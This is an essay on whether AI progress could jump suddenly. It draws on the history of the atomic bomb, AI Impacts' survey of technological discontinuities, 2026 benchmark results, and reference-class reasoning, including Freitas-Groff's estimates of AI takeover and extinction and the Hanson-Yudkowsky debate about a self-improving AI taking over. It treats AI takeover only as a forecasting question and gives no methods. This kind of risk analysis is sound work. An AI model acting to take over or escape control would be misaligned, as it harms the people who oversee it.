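The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's "moonshine" speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he describes crossing a street soon afterwards and thinking of an element that would absorb one neutron and release two. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the idea in spring 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

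Szilard knew what kind of element he needed for a chain reaction but not which one. Beryllium, his first candidate, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. His patent application had already mentioned uranium as an element that might break up and release energy. After experiments on indium also failed, he gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

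Szilard then wanted physicists to keep any work on chain reactions secret, and asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to talk to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

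*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page of the online supplement about superintelligent AI, uses this exchange to show that even a great expert's first intuition can be a poor guide to drastic change. It places the conversation directly after Szilard's idea of 1933 and raises the question of what physical argument Fermi could have had. But the conversation took place in early 1939, after the discovery of fission, when the open question was the much narrower one of how many neutrons a split nucleus releases. Nobody had measured that number yet, and Fermi, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, thought it was unlikely to be high enough to keep the reaction going.

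The measurement was cheap and quick. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission in an afternoon. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

Fermi's ten percent estimate may have been too low, but we can't tell from one forecast, since events with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten. Rabi was objecting to how Fermi treated the number. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

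The supplement also describes Fermi as losing the argument over secrecy. He did agree in March to withhold publication because most of the others wanted to. But then a French team published its own discovery of the neutrons, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided that the Columbia group should publish too. Secrecy did not become fairly complete until more than a year later.

Most physicists still thought a bomb was remote. They were picturing tons of natural uranium, which indeed cannot explode like a bomb. The outlook changed in the spring of 1940. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that enough uranium-235 could be separated for an explosive critical mass, and in the United States, Louis Turner suggested that reactors could make another fissionable element, now called plutonium.

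| What physicists knew | When | Time until the first bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms hold enormous energy | By 1903 | About 42 years |
| Neutrons might sustain a chain reaction | 1933 | Nearly 12 years |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | About 5 years |
| A working pile sustains a chain reaction | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

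The warnings became more specific as the time left to act on them shrank. Soddy's warning came four decades early, but nobody in 1903 could have said what to restrict or whom to watch. By the spring of 1940 a government could have listed the materials and factories to watch, and it had about five years before the first bomb. Badash and colleagues describe how, even in 1939, nuclear physicists tended to assume that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

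They underestimated how much a government at war would spend. The Manhattan Project cost roughly 1 percent of one year's American GDP, spread over a few years. Grace argues that this money changed the date of the bomb but not the size of the jump in explosive power. If people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would still have gone from no nuclear weapons to very powerful ones.

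People outside the programme had much less warning after 1940. Newspapers had discussed uranium bombs in 1939, but once the physicists stopped publishing, the public could no longer follow the work. Most people learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, after it had destroyed Hiroshima.

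## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

The atomic bomb put explosives about 7,000 years ahead of their earlier trend, and AI Impacts spent years looking for other technologies that had made similar leaps. In 2015 it offered $50 to $500 for a strong example (Hsu, 2015, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). Its list of jumps worth more than a century of progress then had two entries, the bomb and high-temperature superconductors, and grew to ten by 2020.

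### How AI Impacts measured a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions from a bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It then looked for measures, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, that had usable historical data. It dropped many suggestions because it found no such data, and ended up with 38 measures in 21 areas of technology.

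To convert a new record into years of earlier progress, the researchers usually assumed that the past trend was either a straight line or growth by a fixed percentage a year. They then subtracted the years that had actually passed since the last record. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the figures for suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by just over 500 metres, a jump of

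500 / 3.8 − 2 ≈ 130 years.

The group called a jump large if it put a technology at least a hundred years ahead of its earlier trend, and moderate if it put it ten to a hundred years ahead. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful, and if so called the jump *robust*.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which the paper used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern*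 was only 11 to 13 years early. The steeper trend did not continue, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, counts as a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message, because the fastest ships took more than a week. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

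Some jumps also came from gradual improvement that the trend hadn't included. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed that the record-holding ocean liner reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of steady progress appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Grace thinks people watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted a similar jump, which came in 1957 with the first intercontinental missile flight.

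### How many jumps there were

The ten events caused 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 measures, since one event can affect several measures. Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The group found no jump in chess programs or particle accelerators. It also found none in American deaths from syphilis, even though penicillin arrived in the middle of the period it studied.

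Four of the ten events were new ways to get something across the Atlantic quickly. Jumps were also much more common in measures of features that are rarely a technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Counting less certain jumps, these measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. The three measures closest to overall value for money had no jumps, though they were also the hardest to track.

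AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it called the rate of such jumps "extremely low" in its analysis of AGI. The finished survey found fifteen robust ones. Grace wrote afterwards that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

The survey didn't change the other half of the argument, about whether AI is more likely to jump than an ordinary technology. Some people expect a jump because humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, although their brains are not so different. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at physics or engineering, so a designer who aimed at those skills directly might have found many intermediate steps. Others point out that anyone who builds one human-level AI can quickly make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that the same is true of a new audio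 player, which causes no leap because it replaces slightly worse players that are already widespread.

The survey also leaves out the first step of any measure that starts from zero. The first scooter was an infinite proportional increase in the number of scooters, but the same is true of every invention, so such jumps are uninformative. This exclusion matters to people who think AGI will be something entirely new. AI Impacts thinks that any invention important enough to worry about would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

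### A broader list

A list compiled by searching for jumps can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes its own figures as a loose upper bound for this reason. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

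Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass a check as strict as AI Impacts', which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent. He also thought the check was too strict, because it excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in the price of books after Gutenberg.

A reader who had worked on the AI Impacts survey replied that even 32 percent, the share of measures in the survey with a large jump, might be too low. The survey covered seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as plausible big jumps and found jumps in three of them, or about 43 percent. But seven cases are so few that, by the usual statistical test, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. The reader also warned that a category as broad as robotics contains many separate technologies, so one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare.

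Another reader thought the exercise almost useless, because anyone who digs deep enough in the archives can find precursors that make an invention look gradual. This reader suggested asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people it affected. Large ships, for example, developed gradually in Europe but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he hadn't dug for precursors. He had counted wartime radar as a jump despite its several versions, because it progressed so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

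The objection is good if the question is about harm, because a gradual trend gives warning only to people who are watching it. It is less damaging to the AI Impacts survey, which examined whether people who watch a trend can rely on it.

### One set of counts, several rates

The AI Impacts counts can yield very different rates, depending on what one divides by.

| Rate of large, robust jumps | Calculation | Result |
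|---|---|---|
| Per technology | 9 of 21 areas had at least one | 43% |
| Per measure tracked | 12 of 38 measures had at least one | 32% |
| Per new record or other data point | Average across measures | 1.4% |
| Per year | Average across measures | 0.1% |

The claims that 43 percent of technologies jump ahead of their trend and that the chance of a jump is one in a thousand per year can both describe the same ten events, because the survey followed many of its measures for centuries. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a jump is about 5 percent over fifty years and about 1 percent over ten.

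The yearly rate depends on how one averages. AI Impacts also pools the years for all the measures and gets about 0.02 percent, without specifying the size of jump. Suppose one measure has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900 years. The average of the two rates is 0.5 percent a year, but the pooled rate is one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02 percent. Measures that go back to the pyramids lower the pooled rate. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate is probably higher than either average, although better records may explain part of that.

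The choice between a rate per record and a rate per year matters even more for a technology that sets records often. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 13 models that set or matched the record on its general index between September 2024 and June 2026. At 1.4 percent per record, the chance of at least one large jump in that period would be about 17 percent. At 0.1 percent per year, it would be less than 0.2 percent. Neither figure is a sensible forecast. The first rate is too high because frequent records usually mean small steps, and the second would apply only if a year of AI research were as likely to produce a large jump as a year of medieval building.

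Sempere's own estimate for AI was a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a 2 percent chance per year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. Over the next ten years that comes to

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5 percent.

He wrote that he had not reached these numbers in a principled way and had raised his estimate partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was "maybe a discontinuity". GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest previous language model, released only months earlier. But a reader pointed out that its skill at predicting text had improved about as much as OpenAI's researchers expected from its size. Another replied that it could still have been a jump in some other ability, such as writing code, but doubted that it was.

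### Is AI progress smooth?

The same disagreement is much easier to see in AI test scores from 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions, and called Astra "a noticeable step-function change".

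Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than forty tests into one scale, shows no such step. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI puts the gain since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The model furthest above that trend, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, was only about six weeks ahead of it. The index did start rising faster when developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these to lead the index was seven or eight months ahead of the older, slower trend.

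Two models released fifteen days apart in July 2026 show how far the measures can diverge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, a difference well within the margin of error. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Sol scored 7.8 percent. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high, at 30.16 percent, according to *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the software vendor Strands Agents.

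An average of many tests can rise smoothly even if every test in it jumps. Suppose ten tests each go from 0 to 100 percent overnight, one per month for ten months. Their average rises by a steady ten points a month. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) makes a similar point about Epoch's index. He writes that other people see lines going up, while he feels vertigo because he knows which achievements the lines represent, from passing the bar exam in 2023 to finding unknown flaws in software.

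Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result would not count as a jump of any size under AI Impacts' method. The best score rose from 0.5 percent in March to 30 percent in late July, a rate of 80 or 90 points a year. Astra scored 32 points higher about six weeks later, which put it about three months ahead of the trend. No score could have qualified, because going from 30 to 100 percent would take less than a year at that rate, and the smallest jump AI Impacts reports is ten years of progress. In a field that moves this fast, a change could overwhelm everyone's plans and still be only a few months ahead of the trend.

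### Jumps that come from the test

Part of a leap in a score can come from how people run the test. A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model.

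OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize found the same effect with Astra. Astra scored 99.9 percent under a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, instead of 62.7 percent. Many people compared the 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web did so in its launch coverage, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

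The dispute over harnesses is part of a broader one about abilities that seem to appear only when AI systems reach a certain size. Steinhardt (2022), in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "More Is Different". One of his examples is uranium, which reacts only in a large and dense enough mass. In his series *More Is Different for AI*, which includes this essay, he argues that AI systems have also changed in kind as they grew and that people should expect more such changes.

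The usual reply is that some of these sudden abilities come from how the test is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets credit only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent and the model can't go back to fix a mistake, its chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
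|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50 to 80 percent still looks nearly useless on a test that gives credit only when every step is right. As its accuracy rises from 80 to 99 percent, it seems to acquire the ability all at once. A test that gave credit for each step would show only gradual improvement.

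Uranium has a real threshold no matter what we measure, but the ten-step task does not. A steep rise in test scores is therefore not enough to show that an AI ability has a real threshold.

But a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter outside the test. An attacker who needs ten steps to shut down a power grid fails to do so if the seventh step fails, so the damage follows the right-hand column of the table. Someone who measured the left-hand column could predict the jump, much as Fermi plotted the right quantity to predict which layer would make his pile critical. They would need to know in advance which task to worry about and what its steps were.

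## Which past cases should a new technology be compared with?

AI Impacts counted sudden jumps by treating AI as one more technology, alongside bridges, ships and telegraph cables. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon, or as a new intelligent species, would count other cases and get a different rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many classes, and a forecaster can't tell from the rates alone which class to use.

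### One patient, two rates

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An English patient with tuberculosis wants to know whether to go. Both rates are correct, but the first gives the patient at most a 10 percent chance of benefiting, while the second gives a 90 percent chance.

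The obvious remedy is to look at English people who have tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, gave roughly this advice when he recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This often works, but a forecaster who keeps narrowing the class runs out of cases before running out of relevant facts. Perhaps only four English people with tuberculosis have ever moved to Madeira. Eventually the class contains only the patient and provides no rate.

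Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability that gives people real guidance, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. A theory that treats probability as just a degree of belief avoids the problem, but it gives the patient no real guidance because it allows any consistent beliefs. A stricter theory requires beliefs to fit the evidence, but it then has to specify which evidence, and that again means choosing a class. Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to a condition, such as being English. That removes the contradiction, but the patient still has to choose which condition to use when deciding whether to board the ship.

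Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who treats a probability as personal confidence about one patient must still decide which objective facts should shape that confidence. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can reduce this difficulty for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single case. A new technology arrives only once, so these methods would help less with it than with the thousands of predictions a hospital makes.

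### What is AI a case of?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff makes the most thorough attempt to answer this question with numbers. He collected classes that an AI more capable than people might belong to, and estimated how often something terrible happened in each. These are his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
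| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Asteroids, bioweapons and other known threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

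A car recall is not comparable to human extinction, and he gives that class little weight. Combining the classes in different ways, he gets estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070.

The choice of class changes the rate even within a row of the table. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50 percent if humans are the only relevant example of a new intelligent species. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven never wiped anything out, so the average for great apes is 50 / 8 = 6.25 percent. For all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11 percent. The rate falls 450-fold only because more animals are counted as intelligent.

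The row for inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, which would be an overconfident forecast. Freitas-Groff therefore begins as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n harmless inventions, his estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1).

His lowest figure, 0.61 percent, corresponds to 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3 percent, to about seven. Much of this tenfold difference seems to come from whether he counts single inventions or broad categories. If he had begun with one whole extinction and one whole survival, another common choice, the lowest figure would have been 1/83, or 1.2 percent, about twice as high.

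### Why two averages of the same numbers differ 400-fold

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of other species' resources a newly intelligent species takes over. His estimates for fifty years, scaled to allow for AI working faster than people, range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one part in 13 billion, to 50 percent. These are shares of resources, not odds of extinction, and they come only from the species class. Their arithmetic mean is 5.99 percent, about 425 times their geometric mean of 0.0141 percent.

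An invented example with two estimates shows how this happens. To get the geometric mean of the odds, he converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies them together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of estimates.

| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 1% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 50% and one in a billion | 25% | 0.003% |
| 50% and one in a trillion | 25% | 0.0001% |

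The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the larger estimate. The geometric mean keeps falling as the smaller estimate shrinks, even though few people could explain why they believe one in a trillion rather than one in a billion.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the estimates is right and each is weighted by its chance of being the right one. The geometric mean makes more sense if several people have estimated the same thing and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The species estimates fit neither case well. Several are the same human figure divided by eight or by 450, so the differences between them depend on whether gorillas and lemurs belong in the class. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle that question and makes it harder to notice.

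The averages are also rough. Freitas-Groff reports a mean forecast of 30.5 percent for the share of the economy that AI will run, which is below the lowest estimate that went into it, 34.3 percent. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and doesn't want it treated as the final word. It is most useful for showing which comparisons produce high or low estimates.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

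The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to choose comparisons in blog posts in late 2008, while debating whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson chose the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as the closest past case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small group with a brilliant plan rarely gets far ahead.

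Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". A few months earlier, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he had argued that two things that share one property need not share another. A computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition and arranged the transistors accordingly, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He accepted that people can predict this year's Christmas shopping from last year's, because the same causes produce both. Beyond such cases, he thought, resemblance is a poor basis for prediction, especially if the person choosing the comparison has even a slight motive to prefer one answer.

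Hanson replied that nobody can sort features into "surface" and "deep" without knowing the purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolbox. For any purpose, people use an *abstraction*, a description that keeps some details and drops the rest. Hanson took his from the economics of growth, and compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster. He pointed out that thousands of researchers had tested that field's ideas over decades.

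Yudkowsky asked where the abstraction had come from. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still awkward to carry. People notice that shape also matters when they picture putting the object into a box, which is reasoning about causes. Yudkowsky also gave the example of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, either because other people who drank it died or because the poison blocks signals between nerves and muscles. Someone could make the second prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock.

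Despite the tone of their exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that a comparison is only as good as the features it rests on. They disagreed about what justifies trusting an untested idea about those features. Hanson wanted the idea to have worked on familiar things first, a rule that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises as avoiding new abstractions that apply only to distant things. Yudkowsky wanted an account of how the parts work.

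Each demand is hard to meet for AI. Economists tested their theories on economies in which people did the research, and the dispute is about whether those theories still hold when AI does it. Yudkowsky was right that putting farming and self-improving AI in one class assumes most of the conclusion. But his own method works for hemlock because chemists have observed a great many molecules, and in 2008 nobody knew the parts of an artificial mind nearly that well.

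Yudkowsky's main example has also aged poorly, as a later reader commented. He mocked AI designers who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resembled the brain, and compared this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. The leading AI systems now use neural networks. Resembling the brain wasn't enough to make them work, and Yudkowsky noted that earthworms have neurons too. Developers also needed effective training methods, huge amounts of text and far more computing power. Still, the resemblance was a better hint about where to look than he allowed.

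Hanson repeated his complaint years later in *Vet Abstractions*, where he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested abstractions. He suggests checking each abstraction against concrete examples and against other ideas about the same subject. A reader objected that respected scholars had approved one another's ideas about medicine for centuries, though most of those ideas were wrong. Medicine eventually improved through experiments, which don't depend on anybody's reputation.

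### When is a likeness evidence?

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin knew that pointed metal rods attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and he wondered whether they would attract lightning. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the fluid and concluded that the rods would probably attract it too. Philosophers still use his argument to test theories about what makes an analogy good.

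The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed putting the familiar case and the new case in two columns. Likenesses run across the columns. Causes and other connections run down each one, linking the features of a single case to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out her three requirements from 1966:

- The two cases share features that people can observe.
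- In the familiar case, the shared features are causally connected to the feature being predicted, and there is no compelling reason to deny such a connection in the new case.
- Nobody has shown that the new case lacks something essential to that connection.

According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Paul Bartha, another philosopher, thinks that Hesse and the usual textbook advice rely too much on similarities across the columns. In his version, someone using an analogy must first state how the shared features are connected to the predicted one. The connection may be a cause, a reliable correlation or a mathematical proof. The person must then check whether that connection could plausibly hold in the new case.

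Franklin's list shows why the connection matters more than the number of similarities. Gunpowder is a useful rival comparison because lightning also resembles an explosion. Isaac Newton had suggested that lightning was sulphurous vapour catching fire in the air.

| Franklin's likenesses between lightning and electricity | Does exploding gunpowder share them? | Do they bear on whether a metal point attracts lightning? |
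|---|---|---|
| Gives light; makes a crack | Yes | No |
| Tears bodies apart; kills animals; starts fires | Yes | No, many violent releases of energy do this |
| Smells of sulphur | Yes | No |
| Melts metal | Hardly | Very little |
| Colour of the light; crooked path; swift motion | Not closely | A little, as signs of the same kind of spark |
| Metals conduct it | No | Yes, it has to flow through the rod |
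| Exists in water or ice | No | Somewhat, as a further sign that it can flow through things |

The useful likeness between lightning and the electrical fluid is that metals conduct both. Gunpowder shares six of the twelve features, so merely counting likenesses would have made Newton's theory seem fairly plausible, but nothing about gunpowder suggests that a metal point would draw an explosion towards it.

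Franklin's argument meets Hesse's first requirement, since anyone could see or hear most of the features on his list. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because he didn't know what caused points to attract the fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is a sign that Hesse's rule is too strict, as a strong correlation can also support a good analogy. The argument does meet Bartha's version, because points had reliably attracted the fluid in the laboratory. As for the third, Franklin knew of no essential difference, but his list left out one obvious difference, which is that his sparks jumped a few inches while lightning comes from clouds thousands of feet up.

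Benjamin Franklin compared lightning with the electricity in his experiments, suggested that it too might be attracted by sharp points, and called for a test. In May 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a tall iron rod as a thundercloud passed over, and lightning rods have protected buildings ever since. His suggestion about points has held up less well. In field tests in New Mexico in the 1990s, lightning repeatedly struck blunt rods but not the sharp ones nearby, probably because a sharp tip leaks charge into the air and weakens the electric field around it. The analogy correctly identified lightning as electrical but was unreliable about the effect of sharp points, which depends on scale.

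An analogy can be good without making its conclusion probable. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. Nobody knew whether any of these features helps to produce life, so the argument gives no basis for estimating how likely such life is. But Reid claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable", which is enough to make it worth investigating. Similarly, a single past explosion may be a good reason to study a new technology without supporting any particular estimate of its danger.

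Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, because whether an analogy is good depends on facts about its subject. A boiler expert who knows nothing about AI can use Hesse's columns to find the right question but needs an AI researcher to answer it.

### How governments choose their analogies

Officials in a crisis seldom have time to compare cases in two columns. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that history is all they have to go on at such moments. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam. He concluded that officials used analogies to work out what to do, not just to justify decisions they had already made.

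Three analogies mattered most in the American debate over Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave in to Hitler, who soon demanded more. In Korea, American troops saved the South in 1950, but China entered the war when they advanced far into the North. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French. Munich and Korea suggested fighting, and Korea also suggested not invading North Vietnam, which is close to the policy President Johnson chose. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued unsuccessfully that the United States was instead in the position of the French.

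Khong thinks that policymakers often use analogies poorly, partly because of how they find them. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies his work to the Obama administration, which compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. She quotes his view that decision makers pick past cases "on the basis of superficial similarities", and adds that they favour cases that come to mind easily. In 1965 Korea came to mind easily for Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began.

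One success can't establish that Ball had a better method. People drew several different analogies to the same war, so someone was likely to look wise afterwards. Khong's evidence about how officials chose analogies is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the war turned out, although it comes from a single set of decisions. It gives us reason to be suspicious whenever the most famous case is also the first one people think of, as the atomic bomb often is.

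### The record of the outside view

The best reason to use past cases despite these difficulties, rather than just study the new technology directly, is that experts who reason from detail also have a poor record. Kahneman's textbook team, for example, expected to take two years and took eight. Freitas-Groff quotes Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 claim that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" if people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

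Medicine and psychology provide stronger evidence. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent.

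But the formulas came from large numbers of earlier patients whose outcomes were known, and nobody doubted that the next patient was the same kind of case. A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* described such cases as *exchangeable*, the statistical term for cases that there is no reason to expect to differ before seeing the results. For rare and complicated events, this reader saw no justification for either the outside view or the inside view. Another reader worried that even if Yudkowsky could reason from causes without fooling himself, people who copied him might fool themselves.

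The forecasting record therefore strongly supports using base rates for textbooks and patients, but gives much weaker support for using them for a technology unlike any before it. The most transferable lesson is to avoid choosing a class for the answer it gives. A forecaster can do this by writing down several classes before looking up their rates, and then stating what fact about the technology would make one class better than another. Without this precaution, a dispute can become what critics call "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a wide range shows what each side has to assume. On his numbers, people should worry more about AI the more they think its arrival resembles the arrival of humans among other animals.

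## What does the record of past explosions leave out?

Writing down several reference classes in advance stops a forecaster from picking the one with the most convenient answer, but it doesn't help if the same kinds of case are missing from all of them. People record disasters more carefully than years without them, and they can record only events that someone survived.

### Fears that came to nothing

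Historians write about the *Moselle* because her boilers burst, but few write about feared machines that ran for forty years without an accident. In a hypothetical case, people fear disaster from 100 technologies, and five of them cause one. Historians cover all five but only ten of the other 95. A forecaster who relies on their books finds five disasters in fifteen cases and estimates the rate at 33 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

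Two well-documented fears in physics came to nothing: that a nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Both are easy to find because scientists wrote reports about them. Most groundless fears probably left no such reports.

Other dangers are missing from the record because people removed them before anything exploded. In spring 1954 the United States was testing hydrogen bombs in the Marshall Islands, and the success of the first one, Castle Bravo, made another design obsolete. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history of that test, the scientists in charge then cancelled the obsolete device's test, although it was fully assembled at the site. No list of nuclear explosions includes the device, which might have been the most powerful the country ever exploded.

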